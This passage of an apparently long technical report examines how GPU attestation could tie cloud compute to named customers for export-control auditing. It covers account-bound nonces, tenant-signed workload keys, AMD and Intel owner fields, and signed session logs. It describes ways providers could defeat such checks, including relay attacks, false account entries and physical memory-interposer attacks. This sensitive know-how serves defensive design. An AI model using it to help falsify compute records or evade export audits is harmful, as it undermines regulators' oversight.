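In the Japanese example, only the provider's database linked a customer's account to the GPUs it used. An account-bound nonce would put that link in the attestation report itself. Whoever requests a report has to send the GPU a nonce, and the GPU signs whatever value it receives, so the requester can compute the nonce from the customer's account instead of drawing it purely at random. The requester, called the issuer, could be the provider or an outside verifier, such as the chip maker or an auditor.

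The method needs no new hardware, and it would let an auditor count the GPUs assigned to each customer. If the provider had issued a new nonce each time its scheduling software moved a B200 to the Shenzhen customer, the auditor would have found signed reports from 400 different GPUs under that customer's account, enough to put the customer over the export rule's threshold.

### Computing the nonce

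The issuer computes

*n* = *H*(*r*, *a*, *l*, *t*),

where *H* is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, *r* is 32 bytes of fresh randomness, *a* is the account identifier, *l* identifies the lease under which the account has the machine, and *t* is the time. SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, which is exactly the size of an NVIDIA nonce. The issuer has to mark where each input ends, since otherwise account 12 with lease 345 would give the same result as account 123 with lease 45.

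The issuer sends *n* to the GPU and keeps the four inputs. When the signed report comes back, a verifier checks the signature as usual, gets the inputs from the issuer, hashes them again and compares the result with the nonce in the report.

The random value *r* makes *n* unpredictable. Without *r*, a provider could collect reports for leases that had not begun, because accounts, leases and times are easy to guess. *r* also hides the customer, because someone who sees only *n* cannot test likely accounts against it. A provider could therefore have NVIDIA's verifier check a report containing *n* without revealing its customers to NVIDIA.

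A provider could instead send an ordinary random nonce and write the account next to it in a log. This is simpler and shows equally well that the report is new. But the provider could later change the account in the log, and the signed report would still match the entry. To change the account behind an account-bound nonce, the provider would have to find a different account and other inputs that give the same hash, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

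This protection is incomplete if the issuer also controls the GPU. At nine o'clock the provider could have the GPU sign two nonces, one for each of two accounts, and later produce whichever report it preferred. It could also create a substitute report months later and put an old time in *t*, because the GPU does not compare *t* with a clock. An outside verifier can prevent both by requiring the provider to hand over each report as soon as the GPU signs it, and by accepting only one report per GPU for each challenge period.

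Google's attestation service already links nonces to customers. According to Google Cloud, the service creates each challenge in a project, the unit in which a customer groups its machines and permissions, and accepts each challenge only once. Google Cloud also says that the request that uses up the challenge can include an NVIDIA attestation report. The project is identified in the name Google gives the challenge, so an outsider has to rely on Google for the link between them.

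### What a matching nonce proves

Suppose the issuer draws *r* and releases *n* at time *t*<sub>0</sub>, and the verifier receives a matching report at time *t*<sub>1</sub>, with a valid signature from attestation key *K*. If *K* has not leaked, then a device holding *K* signed *n* between *t*<sub>0</sub> and *t*<sub>1</sub>, and the issuer had computed *n* from account *a*. Only a device holding *K* could have produced the signature. Nobody could have known *n* before *t*<sub>0</sub>, except by guessing one value out of 2<sup>256</sup>, so the device must have signed after *t*<sub>0</sub>. And the issuer must have computed *n* from *a*, because nobody can find two sets of inputs with the same hash.

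The report does not show that the account holder ran anything on that device. The signature covers the device's measurements and *n*. The measurements are the same for every tenant with the same firmware and driver, and *n* comes from the issuer. If the issuer had used account *b* instead, the GPU would have signed a report with a different 32-byte nonce, and that report would have been equally valid. The account holder contributes nothing to the report and does not need to know that it exists.

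The report also covers only a moment, while a lease may last for months. If the issuer sends a challenge every morning, the provider can lend the GPU to someone else at noon and take it back overnight. Challenges at random times would make this riskier, but the time between them would still go unchecked.

### One lease in three cases

Hakone Robotics, an invented company, has account A-4471 with a provider in Osaka. Lease L-0932 gives it one H100, whose device identifier ends in 7C1E. At 9 a.m. on December 7, the issuer generates a random value *r*, hashes it with the account, the lease and the time, and sends the resulting nonce *n* to the provider's server.

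In the first case, Hakone's virtual machine passes *n* to GPU 7C1E, which signs it. The verifier recomputes *n*, finds that the device identifier matches the one in the lease, and correctly concludes that Hakone has the use of 7C1E.

In the second case, Hakone's work runs on a different GPU, in a building the provider has not disclosed. Software on the server there forwards *n* to Osaka, where 7C1E signs it, and then returns the report as if it had come from the local GPU. The signature, nonce and device identifier are all correct, even though 7C1E is doing none of Hakone's work.

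In the third case, a restricted company is using 7C1E, but the provider tells the issuer that the GPU belongs to Hakone's account, A-4471. The issuer computes *n* from that account, and 7C1E signs it. No machine has forwarded anything, and the only false statement is the provider's claim about the account, made before the issuer computed the hash.

| Case | Signature | Nonce | Device identifier | Is Hakone using 7C1E? |
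|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right account and machine | Valid | Matches | Matches | Yes |
| Report forwarded from another machine | Valid | Matches | Matches | No |
| Provider enters the wrong account | Valid | Matches | Matches | No |

### Evidence relayed from another machine

Engineers call the forwarding in the second case a relay attack. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes the general form, in which an attacker sends the attestation request to a legitimate machine and presents that machine's evidence as its own. A verifier that checks only the signature and measurements may accept it. A fresh nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker forwards it live and the legitimate machine signs it.

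Measuring the reply time, as when checking a chip's location, would expose a long-distance relay, but probably not one between buildings ten kilometers apart, because that relay would add only about a tenth of a millisecond to the reply.

Relays are a known weakness of protocols that combine attestation with encrypted connections. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) formally analyzed two such protocols, one from Intel and one a draft internet standard, and found that an attacker could divert a connection to a different server. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate, so a client can verify that the machine it reached is in the right state but not that it is the intended machine.

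One defense is to tie the evidence to the connection in use. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes attesting the temporary key that the server contributes to the current connection, while still checking the server's identity separately. A tenant could then confirm that the machine receiving its data had produced the evidence, which protects the tenant against a dishonest host. This is less useful to a regulator, who is not a party to the connection and has to rely on the tenant to report the result. If Hakone had agreed to use the undisclosed building, it would have no reason to report a mismatch.

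Another defense uses the chip's permanent identifier. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organization running a machine sign a certificate containing its processor's identifier. A verifier then checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation evidence. If an attacker presents the organization's certificate with a report from a machine at home, the identifiers will differ and the check will fail. The comparison added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware.

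Sakurai designed the scheme for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, but a provider could sign a list of GPU identifiers in the same way. The list would not expose the relay in the Hakone example, where the report does come from a listed GPU. AMD's alternative signing key has a similar limit. Its certificate ties a report to one cloud provider, so it can expose evidence from outside that provider's fleet but not a relay between two machines inside the fleet.

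### Proving which data center hosts a machine

Sakurai is concerned about physical attacks. In 2025 researchers published two methods, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard to defeat the processor's protections. On Intel machines, an attacker can use TEE.fail to extract the attestation key. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such equipment at under $1,000. Because the attacker needs physical access to the server, a tenant is much safer if the machine is in a guarded data center, but ordinary attestation does not show whether it is.

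Rezabek and colleagues propose to show this with a second source of evidence, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip separate from the processor that records measurements of the software a server starts. The cloud provider certifies the TPM in each of its servers. In the stronger version of the design, the TPM measures the hypervisor and a program that acts as a virtual TPM. That program holds a signing key that works only while the measurements stay the same. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its own report, which Intel's hardware signs. The verifier checks the two reports, the hash and the provider's certificate.

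If the host forwards the TPM request to another server, the reply comes from a different key and the hash does not match. Comparing software measurements alone would not detect the forwarding, because two servers with the same software have identical measurements. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers and formally prove that the design resists an attacker who controls all the host's software but cannot tamper with its hardware.

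The design assumes that the provider certifies only TPMs that are in its data centers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own customers than it could gain. That is plausible for a large cloud provider whose customers are the potential victims. In an export case, though, the provider may be earning money from the restricted customer, who will not complain. In the weaker version of the design, for ordinary rented virtual machines, the provider also runs the virtual TPM, so the link depends on the provider running it honestly.

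Some of this trust could be placed in a group instead. According to Sakurai, the Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a signed registry that links processor identifiers to physical locations, and its members must approve each new machine by majority vote. Members may visit the site to witness the registration, which makes the process costly. Such a registry could show that a provider lied about which building a machine is in, but it contains no information about the building's customers.

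### Account facts that cloud providers already add

Amazon and Google both offer services that put customer information into signed attestation results. Amazon's service, Nitro Enclaves, lets a customer set up an isolated virtual machine, the enclave, alongside an ordinary rented one called the parent instance. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements of an enclave. Four cover the enclave's software and signing certificate. The other two, PCR3 and PCR4, are hashes of the parent's role and its instance identifier.

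A role is a set of permissions that the customer attaches to a machine. Its full name includes the customer's account number, as in AWS's example, `arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/Webserver`. Anyone who knows or guesses the full name can hash it and compare the result with PCR3, because the hash includes no random value. The hash also stays the same for as long as the parent keeps the role.

AWS's hypervisor signs these measurements, so a relying party has to trust AWS to isolate the enclave, read the parent's role correctly and maintain the account behind it. Software outside the enclave cannot request the signed document, and an enclave started in debug mode produces measurements that are all zeros. None of the six measurements identifies a GPU.

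Google's Confidential Space comes closer to linking a customer to a chip. It runs a customer's program in a confidential virtual machine, and Google's attestation service issues a signed token about it. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the token includes the project's name and number, the virtual machine's identifier, and the "validated service accounts" running the workload, which are identities for software rather than people. If the machine has an NVIDIA H100, the token also contains the GPU's unique device identifier, so it can link a particular GPU to a particular customer project. Google's software fetches a default token every hour.

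The token can also include up to six nonces of 8 to 88 bytes, so an outside issuer could insert *n* as 64 characters. Google says it copies these nonces from the token request, so *n* would show when Google issued the token, but not that the GPU had signed *n*. By contrast, Alibaba Cloud says its attestation results have a field for the nonce used to generate the GPU evidence.

| Service | Facts about the customer | Who signs them | What a relying party has to trust |
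|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Hashes of the parent's role and instance identifier | AWS's hypervisor | AWS, for the isolation and the account facts |
| Google Confidential Space | Project, virtual machine, service accounts | Google's attestation service | Google, for the account facts and for checking the hardware evidence correctly |

Neither service gives the customer's legal name. Google Cloud's sample token for an ordinary Intel confidential virtual machine identifies the project only by number. Google publishes the keys for checking the token's signature, so anyone can confirm that Google issued it, but an outsider would need Google's customer records to learn whose project it was.

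### How much providers already control

Confidential computing is supposed to let customers do without trusting the provider, so a fact about the customer's account signed by the provider would seem out of place there. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) examined four kinds of confidential virtual machine and one container service from Microsoft Azure, AWS and Google to see whether they meet this goal. All five required customers to trust at least one party besides the hardware maker.

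Azure and Google used firmware or other software whose source code they did not publish, so customers could not work out the expected measurements themselves. AWS published its firmware, but its tools modified the customer's operating system before launch, and the hardware measurement did not cover the modified system. Eisoldt and colleagues left out Nitro Enclaves because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider. They also left out Confidential Space, which at the time used an older AMD technology and a TPM that Google managed.

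Account-bound nonces depend on whether a customer can put its own data into the hardware report. AWS and Google allow this. On Azure's AMD virtual machines, Microsoft's software requested the report while the machine was loading and stored a copy, so the report could not include a nonce sent later. Microsoft's attestation service would include a customer's value in its own token, but this made only the token fresh. A verifier that sent *n* to such a machine would get it back signed by Microsoft rather than AMD.

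Eisoldt and colleagues describe these services as they were in early 2025, and providers may have changed them since. If the finding still holds, a relying party that accepts evidence from these clouds already trusts the provider for part of it, so letting the same provider add the account requires less additional trust than it first appears. For the same reason, the rest of the evidence gives little independent protection against a provider that lies about the account.

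### Whether an independent issuer solves the problem

The main objection to account-bound nonces is that their accuracy depends on the honesty of the party that issues them. In the third Hakone case, the hash preserves the provider's false statement. A regulator might be worse off than with a plain database, because a chip's signature on a false entry makes the entry look more reliable than it is.

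Supporters can reply that someone other than the provider could be the issuer. An outside issuer would draw *r* itself, choose when to send each challenge, and keep a dated copy of every report, so the provider could no longer rewrite an old entry or prepare a second set of reports. An issuer that saw all of a provider's leases would also notice if one GPU answered challenges for two customers who had each rented the whole chip.

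The outside issuer would still need someone to tell it that lease L-0932 belongs to account A-4471. The issuer could ask Hakone to log in and confirm the lease before the first challenge. To use a customer's name falsely, a provider would then need that customer's help, so more people would know about the deception.

Some independent checking of cloud attestation already exists. In spring 2025 Google hired the security firm NCC Group to assess Confidential Space, and NCC Group (2025) notes that the service now works with Intel's independent verifier. Intel can check evidence from its own processors without relying on Google, but it does not know who holds a Google project. Assessing the system's security also differs from checking whether its account entries are true.

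To find falsified leases, an auditor would pick leases at random and trace each one to a customer, a payment and a piece of work. If a provider has falsified a share *f* of its leases and the auditor recognizes every false one, the chance that a sample of *k* leases includes at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For a 95 percent chance of finding one, the auditor needs to sample 60 leases if five percent are false, or 299 if one percent are.

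A single large customer can matter more than its share of the leases suggests, so the auditor should sample the biggest customers more heavily. The assumption that the auditor will recognize a false lease on seeing it is harder to defend. If Hakone is colluding with the provider, it will have confirmed the lease, paid the invoice and prepared a description of the work. The independent issuer and the auditor are therefore much better at stopping a provider that is careless or acting alone than one whose customer is willing to lie.

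## Keys held by the tenant

An account-bound nonce is only as accurate as the statement of which account has which machine. That statement normally comes from the provider, but the tenant could make it instead. If Hakone Robotics used a private key to sign for each machine it rented, a verifier would not need to rely on the provider's statement that Hakone had GPU 7C1E, because the provider could not produce Hakone's signature.

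This would also help with idle machines, such as the 100 GPUs that the Japanese provider's software moved from an engineering company to a customer in Shenzhen. If every GPU needed an unexpired signature from its tenant, the engineering company would have stopped signing when its project ended, and an auditor would have found 100 GPUs without a current signature.

### Two signatures on one key

The protocol uses two key pairs. Hakone keeps a long-term private key at its own offices, ideally in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key without releasing it. An outside body has checked Hakone's identity and issued a certificate for the matching public key. The second pair is the workload key, which software in Hakone's confidential virtual machine creates for each session. A session on an AMD server would start like this:

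1. The verifier, for example an auditor, sends the virtual machine a random value *r*.
2. Software in the virtual machine creates the workload key and keeps the private half in encrypted memory. The public half is *w*.
3. The software hashes *r* and *w* together and puts the result in the guest data field. SHA-512 gives exactly the 64 bytes that the field holds.
4. The security processor signs a report with this hash, the launch measurement and the chip identifier.
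5. Hakone checks the report as any verifier would, then uses its long-term key to sign a statement approving *w*.
6. The verifier receives the report, *w*, the statement and Hakone's certificate. It then sends a new challenge, which the virtual machine signs with the workload key.

The two signed documents are

*E* = Sign(hardware key; *m*, *c*, *H*(*r*, *w*))

*D* = Sign(Hakone's key; *w*, *H*(*E*), *l*, *x*),

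where *m* is the launch measurement, *c* the chip identifier, *l* the lease and *x* the time at which Hakone's approval expires. The public key *w* is in both, which connects them.

If Hakone loaded its long-term key into rented machines instead of using workload keys, an intruder in any one of them could sign as Hakone anywhere until someone noticed and revoked the certificate. An intruder who steals a workload key can impersonate only one session, and only until *x*.

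### What each signature proves

The hardware signature on *E* shows that software with measurement *m*, running in a genuine confidential virtual machine, supplied *w* for the report. If that software creates the key itself and never releases it, only that machine can answer challenges for *w*. The verifier has to know that the software does this, because a program that accepted a key from outside would produce an equally valid report.

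The provider cannot put its own key in the guest's report. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the guest sends its request to the security processor through an encrypted channel, and the hypervisor cannot alter it undetected. The host can also request a report about a guest, but the firmware then fills the guest data field with zeros and marks the report as host-requested.

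An intruder inside the virtual machine is harder to rule out. Asad and colleagues warn that an attacker who exploits the virtual machine before it requests a report could make it commit to the attacker's key. They also describe a software-only attack on AMD's Milan generation that extracted the secret behind the signing keys, which is enough to forge reports from the affected chips. The vulnerability that gave the attack its initial access has since been patched.

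Hakone's signature on *D* shows that someone with its long-term private key approved *w*. If a verifier did not require this signature, the provider could start a copy of Hakone's software image on behalf of a restricted company, obtain a valid report, and attach Hakone's public certificate. The report and certificate would both be genuine, but nothing would link the certificate to the machine.

If the verifier asked for *D* but not *E*, someone with access to Hakone's key could create *w* on an office laptop. The laptop would answer every challenge, and the provider could list a GPU as busy with Hakone's work while another customer used it.

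Having both signatures is not enough if they cover different things. If Hakone signed only the random value *r*, an attacker could pair its signature with a report from any machine that had answered the same *r*. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* makes the same point about encrypted connections, where a valid identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

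In the third Hakone case, the provider assigned 7C1E to Hakone's account without Hakone's involvement. With both signatures in place, it would have to steal Hakone's key or persuade Hakone to sign.

### Owner fields in AMD and Intel processors

Processors already have fields for recording who owns a virtual machine. In SEV-SNP, the owner approves a launch by signing a 96-byte identity block, which contains the expected measurement and policy, a security version number, and two identifiers that the owner can choose freely.

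The firmware checks the block's signature with the owner's identity key. The owner can also supply an author key, and the firmware then checks that the author key signed the identity key. A company could keep its author key offline and use it to approve a different identity key for each team. Later reports include a SHA-384 digest of the identity key, and one of the author key if the owner supplied it.

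The firmware also mixes the author key, or the identity key if there is no author key, into any secret key it derives for the guest. A machine launched under another company's key therefore cannot derive the same secret, so Hakone could use the secret to protect files it stored between sessions.

An identity block approves an image but has no nonce, expiry time or chip identifier, so the provider could keep Hakone's block after the lease ended and use it to launch the same image for someone else. The new machine's reports would include the digest of Hakone's key. If the image were an ordinary Linux system that downloaded its training code after booting, the new customer could run almost anything on it. The workload key prevents this because Hakone has to approve a new *w* for each session.

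Intel's TDX has three comparable fields, MRCONFIGID, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG. *Intel TDX Module ABI* describes them as software-defined identifiers that help a verifier tell who built a virtual machine, who owns it and how they configured it. The hypervisor supplies all three when it creates the machine. *Intel TDX*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, shows that the data the hypervisor passes has room for three SHA-384 digests but not for a signature from the owner. The provider could therefore put the digest of Hakone's key in MROWNER without asking Hakone.

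| Field in the report | Who supplies it | What the hardware checks |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP guest data | Software in the virtual machine | Nothing |
| SEV-SNP host data | Hypervisor | Nothing |
| SEV-SNP identity-key digest | Firmware, from a key passed on by the hypervisor | This key signed the measurement and policy |
| SEV-SNP author-key digest | Firmware, from a key passed on by the hypervisor | This key signed the identity key |
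| TDX owner fields | Hypervisor | No owner's signature |

A tenant can make MROWNER more useful by writing software that reads the field and does no work until it receives a command signed with the matching key. The launch measurement would show that the software had this rule, so a verifier that knew the software could rely on the rule.

Intel also has a feature, Platform Ownership Endorsements, that identifies the owner of the physical server. According to Sakurai, the owner collects an identifier from each machine and signs a certificate containing it. In a rental, that owner would be the provider or its data center, not Hakone.

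### From a key to a company

The 48-byte digest in an owner field identifies a key, not a legal person, so someone has to certify the key holder's name separately. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) distinguishes the hardware's signature, which covers a measurement and a public key, from a certificate authority's signature, which covers an identity and a public key.

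The provider could certify Hakone's key, since it already does KYC checks. But a dishonest provider could create a key itself and certify it as Hakone's, so the verifier would again have to trust the provider. An independent certifier avoids this. It would have to check that Hakone exists, that the person applying may act for it, and that Hakone can sign a challenge with the key. An ordinary website certificate is usually not enough, because it may show only who controls a domain name.

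One candidate is the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI), a digital credential based on the LEI, the 20-character code that identifies companies in financial transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation oversees both and approves the vLEI's issuers. An issuer checks a company and gives it a signed credential tied to keys that the company controls. Further credentials can name individuals and their roles in the company. A verifier could follow the signatures from Hakone's statement back to the foundation without asking the provider anything. The verifier would need new software, because vLEI credentials are not in the X.509 format that chip makers use for their certificates.

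A vLEI would not settle whether a customer is restricted under the US export rule, because that also depends on the customer's ultimate parent. LEI records can name a parent, but the parent is defined by consolidated accounts, and a company can give a reason for not naming it. Someone would still have to investigate ownership, and do so again when it changed. The certifier could issue short-lived certificates or publish a list of revoked ones. Sakurai's scheme for certifying machines uses such a list, and checking it added less than a millisecond in tests.

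A relying party may also want to know how well the company protects its key. Mihalcea describes a similar need for internet servers, where the relying party wants evidence that a certificate's private key is in a secure module and cannot leave it. A draft standard would let a certifier check this when it issues the certificate, but the check would not cover the module's later state. Keeping the key in a module makes the key hard to copy, but the company can still use it to sign for somebody else.

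Tenants may object to attaching a certified name to their computing. Mihalcea warns that an outside verifier can learn which machines are being checked and when. In the two-signature protocol, Hakone can limit what outside verifiers learn by sending its certificate and *D* only to the auditor, because AMD's and NVIDIA's checks do not need them. An identity-key digest is less private because it appears in every report, so anyone who collects reports can see which machines have the same owner.

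### Extending the proof to a GPU

An NVIDIA GPU's report has no field for the tenant's key, but it returns a 32-byte nonce. Software in Hakone's virtual machine could hash *r* and *w* with SHA-256, which gives 32 bytes, and send the result to the GPU as the nonce. The GPU would return a signed report *G*. The software would then replace *H*(*r*, *w*) in the guest data field of its own report with *H*(*r*, *w*, *G*). For a machine with eight GPUs, the hash would cover all eight reports.

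The GPU's report alone does not link *w* to the GPU's work. A GPU signs any nonce it receives, and *w* is public, so the provider could send the same nonce to a GPU that another customer was using. The virtual machine's report provides the link by showing that particular software collected *G*. The launch measurement must include that software, and the software must request *G* over the same encrypted session it uses to send work to the GPU. Otherwise, it could receive a report from a GPU it is not using.

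If NVIDIA added a tenant field, the GPU would presumably sign the field's contents without interpreting them, as it does with the nonce. The field would mainly add convenience, by letting verifiers choose the nonce freely and read the tenant's key separately.

Some providers rent out GPUs without confidential computing, so the hardware does not show that the workload key is inside the machine, and the host can choose the nonce. Hakone could still sign *G* with its long-term key. The signature would show that Hakone had accepted 7C1E as its GPU, which the provider's database cannot show, but not that 7C1E was running Hakone's work.

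### The formal analysis of attested connections

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* provides the closest formal evidence on combining certified keys with attestation. In that study, Sardar and colleagues showed that attackers could divert attested connections that use TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In ordinary TLS, a server sends a certificate for its long-term key and uses that key to sign a record of the opening messages (the handshake). This lets the client confirm that it has reached, say, cloud.example.com.

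The two protocols studied send evidence instead of a certificate. In both, the server creates a temporary key, has the hardware sign a hash of that key together with the machine's measurements, and signs the handshake with the key. In Intel's protocol, RA-TLS, the server prepares the evidence before the client connects, so the evidence cannot include a nonce from the client. The draft standard, TLS-a, adds a client nonce.

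*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) gives detailed results for TLS-a and for Interoperable RA-TLS, which is the same type of protocol as Intel's. Sardar used ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks. The model allowed for weak cryptography and leaked keys, including the hardware's attestation key, and Sardar specified which leaks each security goal should hold despite. The model did not cover attacks in which a machine changes after the check. Sardar also tested five possible fixes for attestation within the handshake.

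| Security goal | Interoperable RA-TLS | TLS-a | Strongest fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the evidence | Met | Met | Met |
| The evidence is fresh | Not met | Met | Met |
| Keys are protected (three tests) | Met | Met | Met |
| The client has authenticated the server (two tests) | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Evidence belongs to the connection's shared secret | Not met | Not met | Met |
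| Evidence belongs to the handshake key | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Evidence belongs to the key that encrypts application data | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Both sides agree on all parameters | Not met | Not met | Met |

Without server authentication, an attacker can redirect a client trying to reach cloud.example.com to a server in another data center that runs the same software on genuine hardware. The second server's evidence is valid, and its measurements match because they do not include the hostname, so the client accepts the connection. Sardar and colleagues add that one compromised machine anywhere in the world could therefore undermine attested connections intended for other servers.

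They propose using attestation alongside the certificate instead of in place of it. In one of their fixes, the server sends both its certificate and its attestation evidence. It signs the handshake with its certified long-term key, then signs both the handshake and that first signature with the attested temporary key. If an attacker diverted the client to another server, that server could produce the second signature but not the first. Standard TLS doesn't allow a second signature at that point, so the fix requires changing the protocol.

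Four of the five fixes, including this one, met both authentication goals but did not tie the evidence to any of the connection's secrets. The fifth and strongest fix added a value derived from the handshake's secrets to the evidence. None of the five could tie the evidence to the key for application data, because TLS derives that key from messages that the server sends after the evidence.

### What carries over from servers to tenants

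*Identity Crisis in Attested TLS Protocols for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) analyzes the identity of a server. In its model, the infrastructure provider's physical machine has a certified key, and each virtual machine on it has a temporary one. Such a certificate would show that a client had reached the right machine in the right data center, but not which customer had rented the machine.

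The weakness carries over to auditing tenants. An auditor who checks only measurements cannot tell apart two tenants running the same software, just as a client cannot tell apart two servers running the same software. A provider could show the auditor another customer's virtual machine and claim that it was Hakone's. The remedy also has the same form, in which a certified long-term key and an attested temporary key both sign the same data.

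Sardar's proofs do not apply to the two-signature protocol. The model behind them includes a client, a server and an attacker on the network, but no tenant, company or regulator. It also assumes that the genuine server does not mislead the client about its identity, whereas a provider and its tenant may both want to mislead an auditor. The two-signature protocol would need its own formal analysis before anyone relied on it to enforce export rules. That analysis could start from the study's formal models, which Sardar has told other protocol designers where to find.

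An early scheme called user-authenticated property-based attestation authenticates the user as well as the machine. Conventional attestation reports a machine's exact configuration, while property-based attestation proves only that the configuration has some required property, which reveals less about the machine and its user. Neither authenticates the user by itself. If the user logs in separately, an attacker may be able to combine one person's login with another machine's evidence. The scheme links the login to the evidence, so a remote party can be sure that a particular user is using a trustworthy machine at that moment. The paper proves the scheme's security formally and discusses its compatibility with the trusted hardware of the time.

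That scheme suits a person using a machine during an online transaction. A training job can run for weeks with nobody logged in, so the tenant has to approve it in advance. Hakone does this with statement *D*, whose expiry time determines how often someone there has to approve the job again.

### Current work at the IETF

The IETF's SEAT working group is designing a standard way to combine attestation with TLS and with DTLS, a version of TLS for traffic that may arrive out of order. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for fresh evidence for each connection and forbids solutions that would weaken the privacy or security of ordinary TLS. It also calls for formal analysis while the specification is being written.

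The group has not decided when the evidence should be sent. At a meeting in November 2025, the IETF official overseeing the group said that nothing was excluded yet and asked members to discuss use cases before adopting drafts, according to the minutes in the IETF's *SEAT*. Members have since submitted competing proposals, none of which is a standard.

*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Reddy, 2026) proposes adding evidence to the long-term credentials that TLS already uses. *Intra-handshake Attestation* (IETF, September 2026) argues against sending evidence during the handshake and examines possible ways of tying it to the connection, some of which fall outside the group's charter. Two July drafts try to give the discussion a common basis. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (IETF, 2026) compares the options and records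 members' opinions, and *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes shared terms and a general pattern for tying evidence to a connection.

Sardar prefers to send the evidence after the handshake, when all the connection's keys exist. The client and server first set up an ordinary TLS connection using the server's certificate. The client then sends a request with a unique value, and the server replies with evidence that depends on this value and on secret material from the connection. The client can repeat the request later, which matters for a connection that stays open for days.

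Mihalcea's draft proposes that any solution should tie evidence to both the connection and the identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine. Mihalcea cites a 2026 vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, as an example of what can go wrong when evidence is not tied to a connection. Mihalcea also asks for repeated attestation during a connection, but concedes that a machine could still change between two checks. In one of the draft's use cases, a governance body checks evidence from autonomous AI agents, with requirements that depend on each agent's risk level.

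None of these drafts certifies a tenant, but a tenant could use the resulting standard to send its own proof. TLS can authenticate either side of a connection, so Hakone's virtual machine could connect to an auditor's server and present its evidence with a certificate that Hakone had issued for the workload key. The auditor would have to accept Hakone's long-term key as the authority for that certificate.

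### What the auditor can conclude

If both signatures, the certificate and the evidence pass, the auditor can conclude that someone controlling Hakone's certified key authorized this workload in this environment. That person could be a director, a contractor, or an engineer who wrote a script to approve every request. The workload is the software in the launch measurement, and it may have loaded other programs since. The environment is the virtual machine and any GPUs whose reports it included. The auditor doesn't need the provider's customer database to conclude this, but still has to trust the chip makers, the certifier and whoever looks after Hakone's key.

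## Signed records of each session

Hakone's approval and the hardware's signature are evidence about the start of a session. Months later, an auditor may need to know who had GPU 7C1E on a particular afternoon, and a proof from login does not show that. In the Japanese example, the Shenzhen company crossed the export threshold only after it had begun renting.

To catch such a change, the provider would have to record the whole period of use. A session record is a signed entry showing which account or key had which machine, and when. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, lists audit trails that are hard to falsify as one of four ways to verify what AI developers and operators do, and suggests that cryptography could help produce them.

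### What a record contains

Record number *i* could have this form:

*R*<sub>i</sub> = (*i*, *H*(*E*<sub>i</sub>), *k*<sub>i</sub>, *g*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>i</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>, *h*<sub>i−1</sub>),

where *H* is a hash function, *E*<sub>i</sub> is the attestation evidence, *k*<sub>i</sub> is the customer's account or public key, *g*<sub>i</sub> is the allocation (a list of GPU identifiers), *s*<sub>i</sub> and *e*<sub>i</sub> are the start and end times, and *h*<sub>i−1</sub> is the hash of the previous record. The provider hashes the finished record to get *h*<sub>i</sub>, signs that hash, and copies it into the next record.

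The log needs to contain only a hash of the evidence. The provider can store the full reports and certificates elsewhere, and an auditor can check them against the hash.

In practice, a provider would write one entry when a session starts and another when it ends. The end time isn't known at the start, and a provider that waited until the end to write anything would have no record to show an auditor while the job was running. The examples below combine the two entries.

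### Who signs the record

If only the provider signs the session record, Hakone can still deny having used 7C1E, because the provider could have written the entry without Hakone's knowledge. The signature only stops the provider from later denying that it recorded Hakone as the user.

If Hakone also signs with its certified key, it can no longer deny accepting the GPU. It could claim that someone stole the key, but would then have to explain why it had not revoked the certificate. Hakone should sign the end of the session as well as the start. Otherwise the provider could record an end time two days late and give the GPU to someone else in the meantime.

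The provider and Hakone could still agree to sign a false entry. To limit what they can falsify, the auditor sends a new nonce at intervals, and Hakone's virtual machine answers with its workload key and a new report from the GPU. Neither party can then claim that the GPU was broken, in storage or attached to another machine at that moment.

| Evidence for the entry | What the provider can't deny | What the tenant can't deny | What remains unproven |
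|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | It recorded this account on this GPU for these times | Nothing | Whether the tenant had any part in the session |
| Provider's and tenant's signatures | It also agreed these terms with the holder of the tenant's key | Someone with its key accepted the GPU for these times | Whether the tenant's machine had the GPU |
| Both signatures and device evidence at intervals | The GPU was serving the tenant's machine at each check | Its machine had the GPU at each check | What happened between checks |

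### Three sessions on one GPU

Suppose the Osaka provider's log for 7C1E has three entries. The table below uses invented hashes, much shorter than real ones, and leaves out the evidence hashes and the GPU identifier.

| Entry | Account | Start | End | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-4471 (Hakone) | Dec 7, 09:00 | Dec 9, 18:00 | 0000 | 5e1a |
| 2 | A-5120 | Dec 10, 08:00 | Dec 12, 20:00 | 5e1a | b37c |
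| 3 | A-4471 (Hakone) | Dec 14, 09:00 | Dec 16, 17:00 | b37c | 90d4 |

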